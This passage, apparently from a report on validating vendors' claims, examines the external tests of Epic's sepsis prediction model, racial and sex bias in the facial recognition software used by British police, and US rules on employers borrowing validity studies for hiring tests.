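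The model's reliance on doctors does not explain all of the last drop. Records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop might therefore have happened even without the reliance on doctors. The researchers suspect that the antibiotic input caused some of the rest, but they did not test the model without it, and removing the scores that came after blood cultures reduced performance more than removing those that came after antibiotics.

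### Version 1 elsewhere, and Epic's other models

A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals outside the Michigan study, so its results can't be attributed to conditions at Michigan. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have the abnormal readings that sepsis produces, even when they don't have sepsis.

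Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65. All eleven were below Epic's range. The review excluded some published tests, but the pattern is still too consistent for one hospital's settings to explain.

The same review shows that the accuracy of Epic's figures varies from model to model. For its Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care, Epic reported an AUROC of about 0.80, and outside tests averaged 0.79. For its model of patients nearing the end of life, Epic reported 0.89 and outsiders found 0.76. Confirming Epic's figures for one model would therefore have given a hospital little reason to trust its figures for the next. Even a figure close to the outside average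 can be wrong for a particular buyer. Individual results for the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.63, in a small group of Covid patients, to 0.85.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed much of what its critics had complained about. For training, it replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain the model on data from their own past patients before using it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still had version 1.

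Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The four systems got 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so Epic's range was broadly right, though two of the systems scored above it.

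The new version also outperformed the old one at every site on the same patients. When the researchers counted only the scores that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUROCs fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. The old model had lost all its predictive ability in the equivalent test at Michigan.

However, Version 1's results in this study show the risk of comparing AUROCs between studies. The model scored 0.63 at Michigan in 2021 but between 0.65 and 0.84 here, depending on the site, although nobody had improved it. This study used a different definition of sepsis and included many patients who spent a few hours in an emergency department and went home, whom a model can easily rank as low risk.

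There is also some risk of circularity. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and doctors at these hospitals could see version 2's alerts. An alert that prompts those orders helps create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions.

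### Thresholds do not travel

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases per 100 encounters | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
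| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's positive predictive value can be calculated from the other figures in its column. Of 32,642 encounters, 1,345 involved sepsis, and the alarm caught 60% of them, or 807. It also went off for 17% of the 31,297 other encounters, producing about 5,320 false alerts. The 807 correct alerts are therefore 13% of all alerts.

The study also gives a higher incidence for Michigan, 5.9%, which yields 18% in the formula. The two incidences differ because the study excluded some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so the researchers left out everyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm's 60% is a share of the remaining cases, and as a share of all Michigan's cases it is about 42%.

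The table also shows that adjusting another hospital's results for the local base rate may not make them accurate. If Michigan had applied Emory's sensitivity and specificity to its own incidence of 4.1%, it would have predicted a positive predictive value of 30%. That is more than twice the actual value, because specificity was only 83% at Michigan, compared with 94% at Emory. MetroHealth's alerts were more reliable than Michigan's, even though its sepsis rate was less than half as high.

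Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. If it used Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would get fewer alerts, but the alarm would miss more cases. For example, if only half of the patients it catches at 14 ever reached 37, it would find about 400 of its 1,345 cases instead of 807. If Emory used Michigan's threshold, it would catch more cases but also get more false alerts. Epic has suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model. That is too high for Michigan to catch 60% of cases, while the other three hospitals could do so with a higher threshold. The scores are not probabilities, and each hospital had retrained the model, so there is no reason to expect a score of 25 to mean the same thing at two hospitals.

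Wong and colleagues offer some explanations for the differences between sites. The model seems better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops on a ward. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. In addition, the data from Michigan and Oregon came from large referral hospitals, which treat sicker patients, and version 1 had also done worst with such patients.

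Staff at Michigan could easily fail to notice that the new version was better. In the 2021 study, the old version caught 33% of sepsis cases, with a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The new version caught 60% at the same specificity, but its positive predictive value was 13% because sepsis was less common in the later study. At the 2021 sepsis rate, that value would have been about 20%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but it shows why a hospital should track missed cases as well as false alerts.

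### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers retrained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past patient encounters, then ran it on 198,494 new ones without showing staff the scores. They checked the results against three standard definitions of sepsis.

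- Under Sepsis-3, which researchers use most and on which Epic trained the model, the AUROC was 0.89.
- Under SEP-1, the basis on which American hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care, it was 0.94.
- Under the Adult Sepsis Event, which the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis nationally, it was 0.85.

The model, the patients and the scores were the same under each definition, so a supplier could have honestly published any of the three figures. The definition with the highest AUROC would not have produced the most reliable alerts. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts, the positive predictive value was 7% under SEP-1 and 11% under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold under any definition.

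The choice of patients affected the AUROC more than the definition of sepsis did. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Admitted patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A hospital that wants an alarm mainly for its wards should therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

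Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2, unlike its predecessor, stays accurate when they count only scores from before treatment. This holds when the cutoff is antibiotics or a blood culture. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC to 0.75, so the model's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

They give Epic's own range as 0.84 to 0.88, slightly higher than the range Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Epic shares its full documentation only with customers, so outsiders cannot say why the two ranges differ.

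### Counting patients and counting alerts

The AUROCs so far count each hospital stay once, using the patient's highest score. But a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated version 2's accuracy both per hospital stay and per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

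The first method took each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. The second method went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. It gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

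Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then hides the later, useful alert.

Neither the 0.62 nor the 0.86 is the model's "true" accuracy. The hourly method is a harder test because it compares patients at the same point in their stay. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a different method and retrained models, and got between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. A hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watchlist once can use the per-patient figure, but one where every alert interrupts somebody needs the per-alert figure.

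Tufts ran the model as Epic supplies it, without retraining, and the per-patient AUROC was in line with Epic's figures. Version 2's success may therefore owe less to retraining, and more to the change of definition, than it seems. All four health systems in Wong's study had retrained the model, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed.

### From accuracy to patients' health

An accurate alarm helps patients only if staff act on it early enough to make a difference. The evidence for this benefit is much thinner. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has found better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared one hospital before and after the alerts began and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. But staff who are watching for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody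 lives longer. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic has cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was linked to a 4% reduction in mortality among people with sepsis. That association is open to similar doubts.

Such evidence is rare for medical AI in general. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health,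 and companies sponsored 32.

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the supplier to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The supplier does not have to run a new trial, and the older product may never have had one either. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite version 1 of Epic's model as an example of failure in use, though they do not say that it went through FDA clearance.

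Their count is probably too low, because they looked for trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open in full, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices. A stronger objection is that some devices do not need an outcome trial. More than three-quarters are for radiology, and if a program only measures the size of an organ on a scan, good evidence that it measures correctly may be enough. This reasoning does not apply to an alarm whose purpose is to change what doctors do.

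Tests of accuracy are much more common than tests of benefit. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a study of 903 FDA-cleared devices, of which 505 (56%) had some clinical performance study at the time of clearance. A hospital choosing among such products will often find a figure for accuracy but almost never one for benefit.

### Whether small hospitals can afford to check

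Wong, Dutta and Patel and their colleagues all conclude that hospitals should test these models locally, but the hospitals doing so are mostly large academic centres that employ data analysts. Smaller hospitals may have too little data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining version 2, and Michigan's hospital sees nearly that many in four months. The Mass General Brigham group includes two critical access hospitals, a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals, which together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At their average rate, one such hospital would need almost three years of records to reach 35,000. The two hospitals together had only 102 cases of sepsis in that period, too few for a precise estimate of how many the alarm would miss.

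The easiest serious way for a hospital to test the model is a silent trial, in which it runs the model on its current patients, hides the scores from staff, and later compares them with what happened. Because staff do not see the scores, alerts cannot harm patients or influence the diagnoses used to evaluate the model. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested version 2 this way, and Patel and colleagues call a silent trial the minimum for any hospital considering one of Epic's models. The software produces the scores anyway, so the hospital mainly needs time from someone who can identify the sepsis cases and do the analysis. Dutta and colleagues used automatic searches of the records to identify sepsis cases and checked 35 by hand.

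A hospital that cannot do even this can still run two smaller checks. It can count how many patients would set off the alarm at each threshold, which requires no diagnoses. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of encounters, which might be enough to rule out that threshold. The hospital can also read the charts of 100 flagged patients to get a rough positive predictive value. If 20 of them had sepsis, the true figure is probably between 13% and 29%. Neither check would show how many cases the alarm had missed.

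A hospital that already relies on an alarm cannot easily hide it from staff to run a silent trial, so Wong's four health systems did not test their two versions silently. A silent trial also cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts.

Hospitals can also share the work. The four health systems each ran the same analysis on their own data and combined only the results, so they shared no patient records. A smaller hospital could reuse a method like this instead of designing its own, or rely on a larger network, as the two critical access hospitals did. The combined AUROC for those two hospitals under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, the same as for the whole group. The study of nine hospitals had likewise suggested that version 1 might be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

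This is fairly good news for small hospitals, but it covers only the model's ability to rank patients. Across Mass General Brigham, a threshold that caught 60% of cases had a positive predictive value of 20%. Sepsis was about a third as common at the critical access hospitals, so even with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value there would be about 7%. If its patients are similar, a small hospital can reasonably rely on the evidence that the model ranks patients well, but it still has to choose its own threshold and find out how many alerts its staff will get.

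According to Fierce Healthcare, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued in an editorial published with the 2021 study that health systems should employ data scientists to test models, just as they employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. They expected that many hospitals would be unable to test more complex models, and said developers would then have to publish more about how their models perform and in which settings, or share code and data on request. Version 2 is more complex than version 1, but hospitals have been able to test it in much the same way, because they can compare its scores with diagnoses without knowing how the model produced the scores.

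Epic does not offer its own figures as a substitute for local testing, so the cost of that testing is a weak argument for relying on them. In 2021, Epic mainly defended the alarm by saying that Michigan's researchers had left out the tuning each hospital needs to do first. A hospital that skips this work to save money is using the alarm against Epic's advice. A hospital without an analyst can ask Epic or a larger partner to run the silent trial on its patients, and keep the alerts switched off until it has the results.

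## Facial recognition in British policing

Equality law requires British police forces to find out whether the facial recognition software they buy works worse for some races or for one sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to a force that had little evidence beyond its supplier's assurances.

Police use the software in two main ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people in the street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer uses the software to compare an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with a database of photographs taken on arrest. In both cases, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The manufacturer generally suggests the threshold, but the police can usually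 change it.

### The Bridges judgment

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition, which covered about 50 deployments between 2017 and 2019. The force used NeoFace Watch, software made by the technology company NEC. Bridges complained, among other things, that the force had never found out whether the software was biased. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

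Bridges relied on evidence from Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, who explained that software trained on an unbalanced set of faces can make more errors on particular groups. Paul Roberts, NEC's head of facial recognition products, stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different parts of the world. He would not release the data's exact makeup, size or sources, which he called commercially sensitive. Jain replied that Roberts's statement was not enough to show that the software was free of bias, but accepted that he could not say it discriminated without seeing the data.

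In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal declined to choose between the two experts. It ruled against the force because the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", through their own checks or independent ones, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not enable the force to meet "its own, non-delegable, duty". They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

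The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone was stopped. The judges answered that people also misidentify faces, and that checking individual matches does not show whether the software is biased.

A constable, Dominic Edgell, had also reviewed 290 of the force's alerts and seen no bias. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 were false, and about 98% of the people in each group were white. The court held that these figures could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew the race of everyone who had walked past the cameras. Only about three of the false alerts were for people who were not white. The software would have raised false alerts on them less often than on white people if they made up 10% of the crowd, but more often if they made up 0.5%. The force could not find out the crowd's actual makeup because, to protect privacy, the system immediately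 deletes the facial data of anyone it does not match.

The judgment is narrower than its most quoted phrase suggests. The court had no evidence that NeoFace was biased and did not find that it was. The equality duty requires reasonable steps, and the judges did not prescribe a test or a pass mark. Section 149 binds public bodies, so it places no such duty on an ordinary shop that buys the same software. Because the duty is "non-delegable", a police force remains responsible for knowing the test results. It can still have someone else run the test, since the court expressly allowed for independent verification.

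Jain had wanted to examine the training data for bias. A more direct test is to run the software on people whose identities are known and count the errors for each group. The supplier does not have to reveal its training data for this test, and the results are better evidence because balanced training data do not guarantee equal error rates.

### The test of Cognitec's software

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has carried out several tests of this kind. The first was of NEC's software, for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, under a contract the laboratory won at the end of 2021, over a year after the Bridges ruling (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The laboratory kept the face images it collected and has since used them to test other suppliers' products.

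The most troubling results concern Cognitec, whose software searches the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police make about 25,000 facial searches a month across some 19 million custody photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested facial recognition searches. The laboratory had photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) in a studio-like custody setting, and indoors and outdoors with ordinary cameras and phones. It mixed their custody-style pictures with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out, so any match in the second group was false.

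| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false positive rate is the share of searches for an absent person that produced a match. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.4% for black men and about 25 times as high for black women.

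A threshold of 0.9 removes the false positives but leaves a different inequality. At that setting, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the black volunteers. In a real investigation, it would miss black suspects more often than white suspects.

The laboratory did not state which threshold the police used. The Home Office says that at the police's threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, if that person is in the database. The table shows a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. The figures for 0.8, which most accounts of the test quote, may therefore be the best case.

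A false match in these searches harms someone whose photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect. To estimate who would be harmed, the laboratory reweighted its results to match the mix of people the police arrest. White people made up about 82% of the arrests it used but 43% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. Black people made up 10% of arrests and 25% of false matches, and Asian people made up 8% of arrests and 31% of false matches. Changing the mix of searches from an even spread across the groups to the mix of arrests cut Black women's share of false matches from 37% to 9%.

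These percentages do not carry over directly to the Police National Database. The test included only 60 black women, so the 9.9% could plausibly have been anything from 5% to 15%. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, which gives the software many more chances to match a wrong face. It is also not evenly divided by race and sex. Black women accounted for a sixth of the test photographs but only about 1% of recent arrests. Because most false matches are between people of the same race and sex, the gap between black women and white men may be smaller in real searches, even if the number of errors is larger.

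The pictures were also easier to match than those the police usually have. The volunteers' faces were in focus and their eyes were open, whereas a suspect on CCTV may be blurred or looking away. The test is strong evidence that the software treats groups differently, but it shows little about how often a real search goes wrong.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police leaders learned of the bias in 2024, before the public did. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates later reported that these leaders ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, then reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

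The forces' complaint had some merit. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only seven correct matches in every hundred searches for someone in the database. Correct matches tend to score lower when the pictures are poor, so the same change would probably lose more of them. The police knew something about their own searches that nobody could learn from testing the laboratory's clean photographs.

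But a count of leads mixes correct matches with false ones, and a higher threshold is supposed to remove the false ones. To judge the trade-off, the police needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct matches. They could have rerun the original pictures at both thresholds in old cases where the culprit's identity was later proved. A threshold of 0.85 was also worth testing, since in the laboratory it found 97.4% of those present and reduced the false positive rate for black women to 1.2%.

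Cognitec responded to the published results by saying that the laboratory had tested a version of its software that was several years old. That is a fair defence of its current product, but it does not help the police, because the laboratory tested version 5.5, the version running on the national database. A newer version might do much better, but nobody would benefit until the Home Office installed it. Roberts told the court in Bridges that NEC typically releases a new algorithm every year, so this problem will recur with any supplier. Because a test result applies only to the version tested, the police have to know which version they are running.

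The Home Office's main reassurance is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both examine every potential match, and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance after the test. These checks probably catch many errors, but the laboratory excluded them from its test, so its report does not measure how many. They can also fail. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, describes a case in which retrospective software confused two men of South Asian heritage and police arrested the wrong one. The burglary they suspected him of had happened about 100 miles away, in a city where he had never been. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the database.

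The Home Office has also chosen a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and had the laboratory test it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that, at some settings, the software is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups, but it gives no error rates. In November 2026 the department described the new algorithm as "without bias". The test supports only the *Summary*'s more careful wording, and only if forces keep to those settings. Cognitec's software also had a setting with no false positives for any group, but the police stopped using that setting.

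### The Metropolitan Police's live results

The Metropolitan Police uses NEC's software for live facial recognition. The High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) presents laboratory results for the software alongside figures from its use on the street.

In the laboratory's test, with a threshold of 0.6, about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on the watchlist set off a false alert when the list had 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 did when it had 1,000. On the street, from January to 10 September 2024, the force recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. From then until the end of the year, none of its 453 alerts was false. It recorded 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, and officers did not approach the person in four of those cases.

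The software did better on the street than in the test, partly because the force raised its threshold in July 2024, first to 0.62 and then to 0.64. The watchlists may also help explain the difference. The laboratory watchlists had equal numbers of men and women, but men make up about 85% of those arrested, so a woman passing a police camera probably has fewer lookalikes on the police list. The force may also have missed some false alerts, since an alert counts as false only once somebody has recognised the mistake.

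The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people walk past, which no test with volunteers can reproduce. In the live figures for the first period, about one face in 700 set off an alert, and nearly all the alerts were correct. If false alerts had come at the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, they would have been about 11% of all alerts instead of 2.1%. Of the earlier South Wales Police alerts that Edgell reviewed, 72% were false. That force's watchlists held only 400 to 800 people, compared with an average of about 15,500 for the Metropolitan Police in 2024 and 2025, so fewer of the people walking past were on them.

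The live figures cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission calculated that the force's correct identifications at each deployment averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine people. This percentage does not measure the software's accuracy, because most people on the list were somewhere else that day.

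The live figures also cannot show whether innocent black passers-by set off false alerts more often than white ones. The force deletes the data of people it does not match, as South Wales Police did, so it has the same problem Edgell faced. Even with that data, 12 false alerts would be too few to compare several groups. The practical way to find out is a controlled test with volunteers of known race. On this point the laboratory's evidence is better than the force's own, even though it comes from outside the setting of use.

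### Corsight's software in Essex

Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from a different supplier, Corsight, and two careful tests of it gave very different results. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers on the watchlist walked past cameras in London and Cardiff, and the software recognised them 89% of the time at a threshold of 55. Researchers from Cambridge University had 188 actors walk past police vans operating in Chelmsford. The software recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. If ten wanted people walked past, a police commander would expect about nine alerts based on the laboratory's figure, but only about five based on the Cambridge figure.

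The two tests may not have used the same version of the software. The laboratory ran Corsight's product on video it had recorded on bright days in July and August 2022, with people who had been told not to look down at their phones. Even under those conditions, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The Cambridge test used Essex's own vans and cameras, so its figure of 50.7% is the better guide to what Essex would have got at the time, though another force with the same software might not get the same result.

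The tests' results on race are more similar than the headlines suggest. The Cambridge researchers found that the software was significantly more likely to recognise black people on the watchlist than other people on it. In the laboratory's test, the software recognised 94% of black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory classed the difference as not statistically significant. The test included only 51 black men and 86 white men, so it could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

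The same caution applies to false alerts, which matter more to innocent people. The laboratory judged the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55. At that setting, the software produced seven false alerts with a watchlist of 180,000. Three people, none white, set them off, and the published rates imply that one black woman accounted for five of the seven. Repeated walks by one person, like test prompts written from one template, add less information than independent tests would. The laboratory acknowledges that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups.

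The laboratory's results at lower thresholds are more informative. At a threshold of 50, black women set off false alerts on 2.67% of their walks, and white people never did. The false alert rate is roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist, so the laboratory estimated a rate of 0.267% for black women with a list of 18,000. That is above the limit of one in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most operations, and the laboratory concluded that the software was not equitable at that setting. With a list of 1,800, the rate would be within the limit, and the laboratory concluded that the software was equitable. A force that describes the software as "equitable" therefore has to give its threshold and the length of its watchlist.

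Only six people set off false alerts in the Cambridge study, and four of them were black, although black people made up a quarter of the actors. If race made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. Essex stopped using its cameras in August 2025. It later said it had paused because of the potential bias while it worked with the supplier to update the software. It resumed in April 2026 after revising its procedures.

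Essex had earlier made the simpler mistake of using a threshold from a test of a different product. In its assessment of the software's effect on equality, it promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that error rates would be similar across groups. As the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out, that number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Essex's software came from Corsight and scores faces on a different scale, and the laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not comparable. Even in two hospitals with the same product, a sepsis score of 25 could mean different things.

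In trying to meet the duty from Bridges, Essex Police (2026) lists as evidence the Cambridge study and two sets of American government test results from July 2022, which it marks as "provided by supplier". Kent Police (2026) lists the same items. This evidence is stronger than NEC's statement in Bridges because outsiders did the tests and the supplier only passed on the results. But the 2022 results may describe an older version of the software, and Kent has to consider whether a study of Essex's cameras applies to its own. The court in Bridges did not decide whether one force can rely on a test done for another.

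The software has scanned 353,000 faces without a false match since Essex Police resumed using it, according to a company announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the rate the laboratory predicted for a watchlist of 18,000, it would probably have produced about 62 false alerts. As in London, false alerts seem to be rarer on the street than in the test. The announcement does not show whether the software still misses half of the wanted people who walk past, which was the larger problem in the Cambridge results.

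### Court rulings and legislation in 2026

The High Court's ruling of April 2026 did not weaken the duty from Bridges. Police had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. He and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court rejected the claim, finding the policy much clearer than the one in Bridges. Thompson intends to appeal (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*).

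Thompson and Carlo did not rely on the public sector equality duty, so the court had no reason to decide whether the force had done enough to check for bias. They also did not dispute the laboratory's methods. Nobody directed the judges to the text of the laboratory's report, and they relied on the uncontradicted evidence of a police witness, who said it showed no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The judgment therefore does not establish that the test was adequate.

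Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues regret that the test went unchallenged. They point out that police forces rely on the laboratory's 2023 results to meet their equality duty, although the same work showed that a lower threshold introduced racial bias. They ask who will check that thresholds remain suitable once the software is in use, and they want a regulator with the power to intervene.

In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office announced a law that would require any such technology to be rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Idemia algorithm is to be available to forces from 2027.

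Requiring independent testing would make an explicit rule of what the judges in Bridges hoped police forces would do. That requirement alone would not have prevented the dispute over Cognitec's threshold, because the police in that case had an independent test and chose a setting at which the test had found bias. A rule would also have to cover the settings forces use and what they do with the results.

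Parliament has not yet received the bill. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he listed questions they leave open, including who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and how national technical standards will be developed.

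## Hiring tests and evidence borrowed from other employers

The court in Bridges left open whether one police force can rely on a test done for another. American employment law has had written rules on the equivalent question for employers since 1978. An employer that chooses staff with a test may have to show that the test is valid, meaning that people who do well on it tend to do well in the job. A validity study needs many employees and some statistical skill, so employers have often preferred a study by the test's publisher or another firm. Psychologists have argued for half a century about when employers can safely rely on such a study. Some of them make the strongest case for trusting evidence from elsewhere over a small local study.

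### What the Uniform Guidelines accept

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, require validation only when a test has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another. Four federal agencies jointly adopted the Guidelines, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. As a rule of thumb, the agencies look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer has to justify its procedure or change it.

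Section 9 lists what an employer may not offer as proof of validity, including the reputation of the test or its publisher, the test's name, the number of firms using it, "all forms of promotional literature", and sellers' testimonials and credentials. An advertised percentage like Workado's would not count as proof.

Section 7 lets an employer borrow a study that compared test scores with job performance somewhere else, whether another employer or the publisher ran it. The conditions are that

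- the study meets the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the test is valid;
- employees in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, as job analyses at both places show;
- the study examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that forms a significant part of the borrower's labour market;
- no other difference is likely to affect validity significantly.

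The third condition has an exception. If the study did not look at fairness and the borrower cannot feasibly do so, the borrower may use the test until a study elsewhere finds the test unfair or its own study becomes feasible. The Guidelines expect mainly large employers and test developers to do this work, because a small firm has too few employees in any one job for such a study.

These conditions largely overlap with Reynolds's five respects in which two results must match. The Guidelines are vaguer about time, since they set no expiry date for a study, but stricter about how an employer uses the score. Evidence that supports a pass mark may not be enough to support ranking applicants. That distinction matters more now than in 1978 because so much hiring software ranks people.

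An employer that borrows a study is still responsible for complying, much as South Wales Police remained responsible under its non-delegable duty. The Guidelines therefore advise buyers to make sure, before choosing a test, that the publisher has the supporting information and will provide it if someone challenges the test.

### Whether the Guidelines are still in force

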